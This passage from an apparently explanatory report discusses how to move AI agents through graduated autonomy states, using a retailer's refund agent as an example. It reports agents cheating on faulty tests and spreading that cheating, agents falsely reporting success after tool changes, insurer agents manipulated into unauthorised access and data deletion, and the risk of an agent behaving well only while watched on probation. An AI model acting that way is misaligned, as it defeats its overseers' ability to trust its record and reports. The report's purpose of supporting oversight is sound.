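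The common factor correlated at 0.72 with general ability, so it may partly reflect that ability. Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that the sample of models was small for so many behaviours. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) groups personality-like traits, such as narcissism and a liking for risk, into three factors instead of one. These results can help the retailer choose between models, but they are weaker evidence of whether an agent that has just begun to write bad replies will also begin to propose bad refunds.

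### Cheating that carries over

The training studies changed the model itself, which most retailers never do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined a case closer to daily use, in which the models stay the same and only what they have read changes. The November 2026 study consisted of 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade.

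Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had shown them no earlier work. The gap narrowed to 39% against 32% when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

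Much of the carry-over therefore seems to come from what is in the conversation, which the retailer can control by starting a fresh conversation for each case and keeping one unit's transcripts out of another's. The retailer should be especially careful with logs of blocked actions, because if its agents can read a shared log of refused refunds, some may copy the refused method. In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewing model rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

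The model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Both problems were programming tasks with a faulty test, so the study shows that a fault can carry over to a new task of the same kind. The experiments don't show whether cheating on code would lead an agent to mishandle refunds.

### Why restrict units if faults can spread?

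The retailer should suspend the whole agent after a serious fault if it has reason to think that somebody has taken control of the agent, or if the fault is in something that every unit shares and the possible harm is severe. In other cases, limits on units are useful even before anybody knows the cause.

Limits on units reduce losses whatever the cause, whether a bad prompt, a faulty model or an attacker. If the agent may refund at most £1,000 a day in total, it can refund at most £5,000 during a five-day search for the fault. The cap holds even if the units aren't independent, as long as the enforcement point works and the agent has no other way to move money.

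Restricting one behaviour can also help to find the cause of a fault. If the retailer moves complaint replies back into shadow mode, the agent still drafts them for employees to examine, but customers don't receive them. Employees can also check a larger sample of order answers. If those answers are still accurate, the fault is more likely to be in something specific to complaints, such as a prompt used only for them. If the order answers have also become worse, the retailer should look first at the shared model, prompt or memory.

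Until it knows more, the retailer can restrict the other units according to how much damage they could do. If the agent has invented facts in complaint replies, the retailer might leave the parcel template unrestricted, because the software fills it from the database and the agent has little opportunity to invent facts there. Refunds deserve more caution, because the employee who approves them relies on the agent's account of what happened. The retailer could require that employee to open the original complaint before deciding.

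Every unit's limits depend on the enforcement point, so a fault there puts all of them in doubt. If a £900 refund goes through when the limit is £500, the retailer can no longer rely on the enforcement point to keep deletion suspended either. It should revoke the agent's credentials and stop all the agent's activity until it has repaired and retested the enforcement point.

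## How much evidence should move an agent from one state to another?

Promoting an agent means trusting its record to predict how it will behave with more freedom. A clean record usually proves less about the failure rate than it seems to, and the retailer can calculate how much. Records also go out of date, sometimes overnight when a supplier updates the model.

### How much does a clean record prove?

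The earlier calculation for clean runs in a synthetic environment also works in reverse. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the retailer needs enough clean cases, n, to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 independent cases with no failures. For a limit of 0.1%, it takes 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also derives the figure of 299 for tests of harmful output.

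| Clean cases in a row | Failure rate that remains possible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 598 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses this calculation to criticise the common rule of promoting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten approvals can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. The chance that the eleventh action fails is a different quantity from the 25.9%. It would be 1 in 12, or about 8%, if every failure rate had seemed equally likely at the start.

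A test can also end without a clear result. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must pass at least 85% of the time. After 50 trials, the lower end of the estimated range for its pass rate is 78.9%, so the proposed software reports "inconclusive" instead of a pass or a failure. When that happens, the retailer should leave the agent in its current state.

### How agents break the assumptions

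The formula relies on three assumptions that aren't safe to make with an agent: that the cases are independent, that they resemble the cases the agent will face after promotion, and that somebody notices every failure.

Cases from the same customer or conversation tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the retailer tests ten messages from each of 30 customers and finds no failures. If the agent always gets a customer's ten messages either all right or all wrong, these 300 results provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

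The record may also come from easier conditions. Taneja and Weber point out that an agent earns its clean approvals while a person is checking it, and that promotion then removes the person. The record therefore reflects the reviewer as well as the agent. The retailer can reduce this problem by counting as a failure every refund that an employee corrected, even though no customer was affected. Taneja and Weber know of no way to eliminate the problem using the approval record alone.

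Reviewers miss errors too, as the experiment with Claude Code's testers showed. If the retailer's employees notice only half of the wrong refunds, an agent that fails 1% of the time will appear to fail 0.5% of the time. Ruling out a true rate of 1% then takes 598 cases in which they notice no error.

Single attempts are also weak evidence about an agent that can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails every time. The developer wants to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in live use. The test results support this for up to 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

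An agent that loses its progress when it fails has to succeed four times in a row. If each step succeeds with a small probability p, the agent's chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly Bp⁴. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, so its chance is roughly (Bp)⁴/24, which grows much faster with B. Agents often save files and notes between attempts, so it is safer to assume that progress is kept. This is a mathematical result that assumes each step is no easier in live use than in the test.

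### When may an agent try again?

Taneja and Weber's own rule counts consecutive approvals and resets to zero after a rejection. For a failure limit of 5%, the agent needs 59 approvals in a row. They calculate that an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time takes 392 approvals on average to reach that run. By the same formula, an agent that fails 0.5% of the time needs only about 69.

The rule is weak because it gives the agent unlimited attempts, while the 95% confidence applies only to a single attempt. Even an agent that fails 10% of the time will eventually get 59 clean approvals in a row, after about 5,000 reviews on average.

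The retailer should instead decide in advance how many cases to test and how many failures to accept. For a limit of 1%, it could require no failures in 299 cases or at most one in 473. It must not switch to the longer test after a failure, because that would give a bad agent another chance to pass.

A low failure rate can still produce many failures if an agent takes enough actions. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 actions. Promoting many behavioural units separately adds another risk. If 100 units all have failure rates right at the limit, about five will pass by luck.

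For some actions, no clean record is enough to let an agent act unattended. Taneja and Weber's system never allows this for 13 of its 33 classes of action, including deleting a code repository and reading credentials. The retailer could treat account deletion the same way.

### Amazon's graduated autonomy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, published a detailed promotion scheme in August 2026. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a system that scores each agent from 0 to 100 on five measures over its last 50 actions. A weighted average of the scores determines the agent's tier:

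| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | None | Read and list only |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with unusual actions flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

Every agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To be promoted, it has to stay above the entry score for the whole 50-action window. It is demoted immediately if its safety score drops below a minimum or the system detects a prompt injection.

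To enter a tier, an agent must score at least five points above the bottom of that tier's range, but it keeps the tier until its score falls below the range. This gap prevents an agent whose score moves between 70 and 72 from repeatedly gaining and losing permissions, because the agent stays in T2 until it reaches 76.

An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the retailer's agent is accurate and efficient but often tries to use tools that it isn't allowed to use:

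| Measure | Weight | Agent's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 95 | 23.75 |
| Safety | 20% | 60 | 12 |
| Consistency | 20% | 95 | 19 |
| Compliance | 20% | 90 | 18 |
| Efficiency | 15% | 95 | 14.25 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **87** |

A score of 87 puts the agent comfortably in the trusted tier. Even a safety score of zero would leave it with 75, which is too low to enter that tier but high enough to stay in it. Safety therefore needs its own minimum, separate from the average. AWS includes one but doesn't publish a value. AWS also caps the safety score according to how often operators reject the agent's proposals. If they reject 30%, the safety score can't exceed 70.

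The 50-action window is the scheme's main statistical weakness. Even if all 50 actions are clean, a failure rate of 5.8% remains possible, which is high for an agent about to get full access. The scheme also gives the whole agent one tier, so 48 correct order lookups and two correct refunds could help it earn more freedom with refunds. On probation, the agent can't issue refunds at all. Shajari warns that evidence of good analysis isn't evidence of safe autonomous action. AWS partly addresses this by requiring human approval of high-risk actions in the next tier.

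AWS adds other checks that the retailer could copy. The system adds invented cases, whose correct answers are known, to live traffic, and blocks the release of a new version if it makes any unauthorised tool call in adversarial tests. But this is a vendor's design built around its own products, and AWS has published no results from it. The retailer could reasonably adopt the safety minimum and the five-point gap while requiring far more than 50 cases of each kind of action.

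### Random audits and late results

A study of fraud detection from August 2026 offers a more careful way to decide what to automate. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, considers a bank whose software gives each transaction a fraud score. The bank wants to approve low scores automatically, block high scores automatically and send the rest to analysts. Deng's method decides where the boundaries should be:

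1. The bank sets a limit on errors for each automatic action, such as fraud in at most 2% of automatic approvals.
2. It picks transactions at random for audit, including some that it would otherwise approve or block without review.
3. It waits for the results, because fraud often comes to light only through a later dispute, and uses only those that have arrived.
4. For each possible range of scores, it calculates the highest error rate that is consistent with the audits. It then adds an allowance for how much the risk may have changed since the audited transactions took place.
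5. It automates a range only if the total is within the limit. Analysts handle everything else.

In one example, 6,643 audits of a range of low scores had found 85 errors, and the audited transactions were about 15 days old on average. The highest error rate consistent with these results was 1.906%. With no allowance for ageing, this was within the 2% limit for that range, so the system approved 2,777 transactions automatically that day. An allowance of 0.007 percentage points per day of age would have taken the total over the limit. Analysts decided another 490 transactions and audited 308 of the automatic approvals. Fraud later turned up in 1.48% of all the automatic approvals.

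Random selection can include cases that would be missed by checking only suspicious ones. The retailer should likewise check a random sample of the small, ordinary refunds it wants to automate.

### Why old evidence needs an assumption

Deng proves that past audits alone can't guarantee the current error rate. Two banks could have identical records up to today, but all of today's automatic approvals could be legitimate at one and fraudulent at the other, where criminals have found a new method. Today's results haven't arrived yet, so any method that uses only the records has to make the same decision for both banks. A guarantee therefore requires an assumption about how quickly the risk can change, and the records can't prove that assumption.

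Deng tested the method on three public sets of past transactions:

| Transactions | Automated, with no ageing allowance | Needing human review | Automated, if ageing uses 2.5% of the limit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 84.4% | 24.1% | 5.4% |
| Card payments | 67.4% | 46.0% | 5.4% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 81.3% | 43.1% | 59.5% |

The automated and reviewed shares add up to more than 100% because analysts also audit some of the automated transactions. A period is a day for the online payments, an hour for the card payments and one of the data set's time steps for Bitcoin. When ageing used 10% of the limit per period, the method automated no transactions in any of the three data sets.

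More auditing sometimes reduced the human workload. For the online payments, auditing 5% of transactions left 27.0% needing human review, while auditing 10% left 23.2%, because the additional evidence supported more automation. Auditing 30% raised the share to 37.6% because the audits themselves took so much time.

The results are encouraging, but Deng's test differed considerably from the retailer's situation. Deng simulated the audits and delays, and the system was a model that scores single transactions, not an agent that takes several steps. The method also limits the number of errors, not their cost. Among the automatically approved card payments, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the number of payments.

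### How ageing changes the number of cases

Deng's formula for a clean record subtracts the ageing allowance from the limit. If α is the limit and ρ is the allowance, the number of clean cases needed at 95% confidence is:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − (α − ρ))

With a limit of 1% and no ageing, the retailer needs 299 clean cases. If ageing uses up half of the limit, the retailer has to show a failure rate below 0.5%, which takes 598 clean cases. If ageing uses up nine tenths, the number rises to 2,995. If it uses up the whole limit, no number of cases is enough.

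As more cases come in, the earlier ones get older. Suppose the retailer learns whether a refund was wrong after 30 days, and allows for the failure rate to rise by 0.01 percentage points a day. If it checks 20 random refunds a day and finds no errors, 26 days of refunds provide enough evidence for a 1% limit. If it checks only 10 a day, it never has enough. After 70 days' worth, for example, it has 700 clean refunds but needs 843, and from then on the number it needs grows faster than the number it has.

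The daily allowance for change is a judgement, and setting it too low is dangerous. Deng simulated cases in which the true risk was slightly over the limit. With no allowance, the method wrongly authorised automation up to 99.96% of the time. With half the necessary allowance, it did so up to 60.59% of the time, and with the right allowance, up to 4.06%. Setting the allowance too high mostly leaves employees doing work the agent could safely do. The retailer should set the allowance before it sees the audit results, so that nobody can choose it to get the answer they want.

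### Who should authorise a promotion?

In AWS's scheme, the score determines the tier. But AWS's *Focus area 4*, separate guidance on trust in agents, recommends governance boards that approve changes to what agents can do. The Digital Apprentice likewise requires a person to authorise each promotion. This seems right, because a manager can't learn from a score that the complaints team is short of staff this month, or that another unit's permissions would make the promotion unsafe.

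The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), a specification from an industry association, requires the technical owner and the business owner to approve every promotion. The security team must also agree before an agent can act without prior approval, and a risk committee must agree before it can work autonomously across a whole domain. This spreads responsibility beyond the people who benefit most from the labour saved.

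The association requires weaker evidence. An agent can qualify to issue refunds within limits after four weeks at the previous level with more than 95% accuracy, if it also passes the security and other checks. The framework sets no minimum number of cases, so an agent that made only 20 recommendations in those weeks, all correct, could meet the accuracy requirement even though its true failure rate could still be 13.9%. The retailer should require both a minimum time, so that the record includes weekends and busy periods, and a minimum number of cases.

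### Why should demotion be faster?

A needless demotion usually does less harm than a mistaken promotion, and demotion can also be justified on less evidence. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 clean cases, but a few failures can quickly show that it is higher. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would have only a 1.7% chance of failing twice or more in 20 cases. Two wrong refunds out of 20 are therefore good grounds for restricting an agent straight away.

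When harms are rare, a clean test result is weaker evidence than a single harmful answer. Kaur compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% on a test of 520 prompts. A clean result is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely helps to tell them apart. A single harmful answer helps more, though still modestly. For harms that happen about 1% of the time, the clean result is the more informative one.

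Demoting an agent after every mistake would be too strict. An agent that fails in 0.5% of cases and handles 100 refunds a day will make a mistake about every two days, even though it is well within a 1% limit. The retailer could demote the agent immediately for a serious breach, such as trying to send customer data to a stranger, but demote it for ordinary errors only when they reach a set number. Shajari also suggests a cool-down, a minimum wait before the agent's authority can change again.

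### What does a model update do to past evidence?

After an update, the agent's record describes a system the retailer no longer uses. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update reopens only the evidence it affects. The retailer can keep its test cases, its definition of a wrong refund and its tests of the enforcement point. But 299 clean refunds by the old model don't show how often the new one fails.

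*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes the stricter rule of suspending the agent whenever its model version changes, until it passes validation again. This is safe but disruptive, especially if the supplier updates the model often. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would instead replay earlier tests after an upgrade and automatically demote the agent if an important measure got worse.

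Experiments give mixed evidence on how much model updates matter. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, studied small programs that help a model decide where to zoom in on a screenshot before clicking. They twice moved these programs to a larger model from the same provider. The programs' effect on accuracy shifted by up to 11.5 percentage points, but none detectably changed from helpful to harmful or the reverse. Because no such change was detected, the experiment can't show how well a small retest would catch one.

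*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared six pairs of older and newer models on individual questions. The newer model got some questions wrong that the older one had got right. These weren't only the ones that were hardest for the older model, and no single warning sign predicted them across all types of task. The retailer therefore can't rely on retesting only the difficult refunds.

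It also matters whether a retest has to detect harm or rule it out. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) reports a simulation in which a new model's performance fell by slightly more than the permitted amount in one of 32 groups of cases. A rule that released the model unless a test detected harm let it through 99.7% of the time. A rule that required evidence that every group was within the permitted decline let it through only 2.6% of the time. But the stricter rule needs a lot of data. In a small test with real data, it kept the old model every time because there wasn't enough evidence to approve a new one.

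Small declines can also add up. If the retailer compares each version only with the one before and tolerates a decline of half a percentage point each time, five updates could make the agent 2.5 points worse. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, recommends comparing every version with a fixed reference, freezing each new version before drawing fresh test cases, and then trying it on a small share of live work. If developers use the test results to adjust the agent, they need new cases to test it again.

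The grader needs checking too. In one of Lonkar's statistical simulations, which involved no real agent, a grader that scored new versions too generously let at least one harmful update through in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, each with ten proposed updates. When the procedure measured the grader's bias and corrected for it, no harmful updates got through.

Changes to tools can be just as disruptive, and a long record can make the disruption worse. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed agents' tools without telling them. Agents with experience of a task then mostly failed, while agents new to it mostly succeeded. The experienced agents copied their earlier tool calls without checking the current instructions, and then reported success. Announcing the change barely helped. If the retailer's payment provider started expecting amounts in pence instead of pounds, the agent with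 the best record might therefore be the most likely to refund 40p instead of £40.

The retailer's safest option is to stay on a fixed model version for as long as the supplier allows. Meanwhile, it can run the new version in shadow mode on the same messages and switch only when the evidence is good enough. If the supplier withdraws the old version before then, refunds should require an employee's approval again. After a change to a tool, the retailer should test the agent with its saved memory, because a fresh copy might pass where the working agent would fail.

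### Could an agent behave well only on probation?

A capable agent might work out that good behaviour earns it more freedom, then behave differently once it has that freedom. Models can often recognise tests, so they might recognise a probation period too. Collecting more clean cases doesn't solve this problem, because such an agent would produce a clean record however long the probation lasted.

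Suppose the retailer starts out 90% sure that its agent is reliable, failing 0.1% of the time. It gives a 9% chance that the agent is careless, failing 5% of the time, and a 1% chance that the agent is behaving well only for the probation. After 299 clean refunds, the retailer can practically rule out carelessness. But the chance that the agent is behaving well only for the probation has risen slightly, to about 1.5%, because such an agent would produce a clean record.

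Kaur argues more generally that if a model bases its behavior on whether it thinks it is being tested, all its answers depend on that one judgment. More tests of the same kind then provide little new information.

The retailer can make probation harder to distinguish from ordinary work by continuing to audit refunds at random after promotion, without telling the agent which ones it will check. AWS's invented cases in live traffic serve a similar purpose, if they are realistic enough. The retailer can also promote the agent in small steps, so that each promotion gives it only slightly more power to misuse.

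Above all, the retailer can limit what the agent could gain by waiting. Suppose the agent may refund up to £50 without approval, and employees audit a random 10% of those refunds on the same day. If the agent started issuing wrong refunds, employees would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the first 29, assuming they recognise a wrong refund when they check it. Those 29 refunds would cost at most £1,450. A retailer that can afford this loss can let the agent issue small refunds without knowing whether its good behaviour is sincere. It can't cap the harm from wrongly deleted accounts in the same way, so an employee should still have to approve each deletion, however good the agent's record is.

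## Do laws, guidance and organisations use these states?

Official texts describe something close to most of the five use states, usually under other names. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties cover only certain high-risk uses. Guidance specific to agents is more detailed but voluntary.

### What does the EU AI Act require?

The AI Act of 2024 binds companies directly, without each country having to pass its own version. Most of its duties fall on providers, which supply an AI system under their own name, and deployers, which use one in their work. A retailer that buys an agent from a supplier is normally a deployer.

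High-risk systems include those that select job applicants or judge whether a person is creditworthy. An agent that answers parcel questions and issues refunds would normally fall outside this category. If the retailer also wanted an agent to rank job applicants, four articles would matter:

| Article | What it provides | Whom it binds | Closest use state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | Each country sets up a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new system under an authority's supervision for a limited time | Member states; companies choose whether to take part | Synthetic environment or conditional use, depending on the agreed plan |
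| 60 | A provider may test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before release, under an approved plan | Providers that run such tests | Shadow mode or conditional use |
| 20 | A provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it | Providers | Suspension, unless a correction is enough |
| 26 | A deployer with reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must report this and suspend its use | Deployers | Suspension |

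Article 60 comes closest to a rule for intermediate use. A test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. The people involved must normally give informed consent. People must also be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

Shadow mode easily meets the condition about reversal because nobody acts on the output. The condition would be much harder to meet for an agent that emails rejections to job applicants, because another applicant may have the job by the time somebody notices a mistake.

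A regulatory sandbox under Article 57 can also include supervised tests in real conditions, so an agent in a sandbox isn't necessarily working with invented data. If nobody can adequately reduce a significant risk, the authority can suspend the tests.

Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend use of "that system". It doesn't mention suspending a single function, so a retailer might not comply if it stopped its agent from ranking applicants but let it keep scheduling interviews. California's 2026 rules for driverless cars, by contrast, allow partial restrictions.

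The original timetable applied all four articles from 2 August 2026, with a later date for high-risk systems built into products such as machinery. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Articles 20 and 26 contain some of those duties, so a company needs to check the amended timetable before treating them as binding in December 2026. That proposed postponement didn't cover Articles 57 and 60, which are in a separate chapter.

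### Voluntary guidance for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority publishes a voluntary framework for organisations that deploy agents. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a summary by the company LatticeFlow of version 1.5 of the framework from June 2026, lists 94 controls for 18 risks.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a voluntary authorization profile. The profile is a written record of what one agent may do in one workflow, who is responsible for it, and what evidence would justify giving it more freedom.

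The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, has issued guidance for banks and insurers. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes its 12 practices as a reference for boards and senior managers, not as an international standard. The FSB published a draft in June 2026 and the final version on 15 October.

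The table gives the closest match to each use state in these texts:

| Use state | Singapore, as summarised by LatticeFlow | World Economic Forum | June draft by the FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Gradual rollout, starting with trained users and low-risk systems | No separate stage between the sandbox and live operation | Pilot phases before deployment |
| Read-only | Read-only access to sensitive databases unless the agent strictly needs to write | Separate permissions for reading and writing | People carry out payments in place of the agent |
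| Conditional use | Human approval before payments, deletions and outside messages | Each action marked as permitted, conditional or prohibited | Human approval, or two approvals, above a set value |
| Synthetic environment | Realistic tests before deployment, and isolation for risky tasks such as running code | A sandbox that mirrors live conditions but prevents irreversible actions | Supervised experiments in a controlled environment |
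| Suspension | A way to take the agent offline | Tested ways to pause the agent, revoke its access and shut it down safely | A kill switch, ranging from full shutdown to a gradual handover to people |

Of these states, shadow mode has the weakest match in existing laws, guidance and practice. A pilot or gradual rollout usually lets the system affect some real work, so it limits the damage from mistakes but doesn't prevent it. The World Economic Forum acknowledges that a sandbox can't fully reproduce live conditions, yet its deployment phase goes from the sandbox to live operation under conservative limits. The retailer would benefit from adding a shadow stage between the two.

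The guidance is better on approvals. Singapore's framework, as LatticeFlow summarises it, matches the level of approval to the risk instead of having people review everything. This is sensible because reviewers' attention fades quickly. The framework also has the system fail closed when the approval process breaks down, for example when no supervisor is available, whereas Oathpost fails open by default.

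*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six agencies including CISA and NSA in the US, recommends deploying agents in phases. This is also advice, and creates no new legal duty for private companies.

### How the authorization profile works

An agent can have several of the World Economic Forum's profiles, one for each workflow. The retailer could write one for order questions and another for refunds, so the profiles suit behavioural units better than a single approval of the whole agent does.

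Each profile has seven parts:

- the agent's identity and the limits of its job
- the workflow, users, systems and data involved
- the actions it may take, and those that need approval
- the technical controls that enforce these limits
- the evidence needed for release and for any later promotion
- monitoring results, incidents and changes
- the people who approved it, and when they must review it again

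The organisation records whether each action with serious consequences is reversible, who must approve it and where to send a difficult case. The profile also has a completion test for each part. For example, the part on controls isn't complete until the organisation has built the controls into the live system and tested that it can pause the agent and revoke its access. A retailer that had only written "employees can stop the agent" would fail this test.

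The World Economic Forum also has a rule for helpers. If P is the set of actions an agent may take and H is the set its helper may take, then while working for that agent the helper may take only the actions in both sets:

P ∩ H

Suppose the retailer's agent may look up orders and issue refunds, while a helper may look up orders and delete accounts. When the agent calls the helper, the helper may only look up orders. This prevents the agent from deleting an account through the helper. For the rule to work, the enforcement point has to identify which agent started each request, so the retailer can't let the helper act under a shared password.

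The profile comes from working groups, workshops and interviews, and the World Economic Forum calls it an early contribution that will need revision. The profile requires organisations to set thresholds for promotion but doesn't specify the numbers, so a retailer could complete every part of it and still promote an agent after ten refunds without a problem.

### How far does guidance for banks go?

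The FSB's June draft describes several responses to poor performance. Mild concern might call for more testing and closer monitoring. More serious problems might call for extra human oversight, or for limiting the system to lower-risk areas "until concerns abate". The FSB adds that these measures are often temporary, while the institution fixes the underlying problem.

This is close to demotion, and it can apply to only some of a system's tasks. For example, a bank whose agent made mistakes with business loans could keep using it for simple account questions. The draft gives no test for when concerns have abated, but it does recommend setting performance thresholds, where possible, before seeing the results. That would make it harder for a manager to declare the problem over because staff were busy.

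The draft also recommends limiting an agent's contact with outside systems, data and other agents until the institution is confident that the agent can handle it safely. For payments, it suggests keeping the agent away from the payment system and having a person carry out the transaction.

The final version still emphasises approval. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that revisions after consultation added more on agents and that the practices remain voluntary.

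The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) proposed something much closer to use states in its *Response to Consultation*. An institution's records would show whether each system is approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment. The last status is a useful addition because it would cover an agent whose model has changed since its last tests. The institution would also reconsider its decision whenever a change takes a system outside its approved limits. AIUC has its own standard for AI systems and recommended outside assessments in some cases, so it may benefit if regulators adopt such ideas.

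US bank regulators accepted conditional use long before anyone deployed language-model agents. In their 2011 supervisory guidance on model risk, they told banks to keep a model with significant deficiencies out of use, or to allow it only under very tight constraints until the problems were resolved. The FSB cites newer guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and other US agencies, dated 2026, which is the source for current wording. The regulators wrote the 2011 guidance with models that produce estimates in mind. Rules for such models can omit controls an agent needs, such as limits on its tools and a way to cancel queued actions.

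### What do organisations report doing?

The FSB says financial institutions often begin with AI in less critical work and extend its use as they become more comfortable. Its draft includes an example of conditional use at a large international bank. An agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes detection rules, and the bank's fraud team reviews every rule before it takes effect.

The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The FSB reports that the agent helped to cut fraud losses by more than 20% from the same period a year earlier. This shows that an agent can be useful without permission to act alone. It's unclear how much of the fall came from the agent, since losses also depend on what criminals attempt and on the bank's other defences. It's also unclear what the approvals prevented, because the draft doesn't include the number of proposed rules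 the team rejected.

A life insurer's tests had a more worrying result. DIGIT reports from the final version that people could manipulate the insurer's agents into trying to enter systems they weren't authorised to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. These findings are a good argument for confining an agent before giving it access to live systems.

Some larger banks record what each agent may do and which tools it can access. The FSB's draft describes a few that "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries and then reuse it in several places. This saves work, but certifying the agent alone would miss harmful combinations with other tools. The draft doesn't name the institutions that gave these accounts, so outsiders can't check them.

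*Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025) covers a wider range of organisations, through a survey of 306 practitioners and interviews about 20 deployments. Of the production agents in the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

This suggests that most of those teams gave their agents little autonomy, but the number of steps is a poor measure of how much harm an agent could do. An agent could delete an account in its second step or safely read 50 orders in a row. The figure also doesn't show whether the person approved an action, corrected an error or just asked the next question. The survey relied on people who chose to answer, and the interviews concerned agents that had reached real use, so projects that organisations rejected or abandoned are underrepresented. Agents have also become much more capable since 2025.

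### Are organisations becoming more cautious?

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports survey results from VentureBeat, a technology news site, which asked organisations whether they let agents make certain changes to live software after automated tests but no human review. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said that theirs did so or was building towards it within a year. By August, the figure had fallen to 56%.

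The August figure of 56% combines the 32% that already allowed such changes with the 24% that were working towards it. Those who already allowed it did so for specific low-risk agents or changes, so many of them were using a form of conditional use. The 56% doesn't measure how many organisations trust agents with everything. Meanwhile, the share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

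The survey had 140 respondents in August. Since 16% of them worked at organisations without autonomous agents, the 56% is a share of about 118 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the sample wasn't random.

The July and August respondents were also separate groups, so the survey didn't track the same organisations over time. More of the August group had the final say over buying AI, 53% compared with 44% in July. This doesn't seem to explain the fall, because the share dropped even further among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. But fewer than 75 people in the August sample had that role, and the two groups could have differed in other ways, such as company size. Plumb acknowledges that the results may not reflect a change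 across all businesses and don't show what caused the change.

Among respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% reported that at least one agent or language-model feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed in the previous 12 months. This isn't a failure rate for agents, because an organisation with 200 agents and one failure counts the same as an organisation whose only agent failed. Still, it supports the case for limited live use between passing a test and receiving full permission.

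Respondents still seem to use automated tests. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month. When asked which area of reliability spending would grow most, 30% chose human review and 21% chose automated evaluation. These answers are consistent with organisations using tests to inform a decision that a person still makes.

### Does graduated approval work better than a single decision?

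These surveys don't show whether graduated approval works better than approving or rejecting agents outright. They don't compare similar organisations that use each approach, or measure the effects on incidents, costs or delays. The live customer-support trial described earlier doesn't show this either, because it compared an agent with people.

Comparing raw incident counts could be misleading. A careful retailer puts its riskiest agents under the tightest limits, so those agents may have more incidents than unrestricted ones even if the limits work well. Organisations that log every blocked action may also report more problems because they notice more of them. Costs are also hard to assess, because a company can easily count the hours employees spend on approvals but not the wrong refunds those approvals prevented.

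A fair test would assign similar agents at random to graduated or all-or-nothing approval, then follow both groups for the same period. It should include agents that the second group rejected, because the work those agents would have done is part of the cost of a single decision. Suppose 10% of agents under one system have a serious incident each year, and 5% do under the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of agents needed in each group is about:

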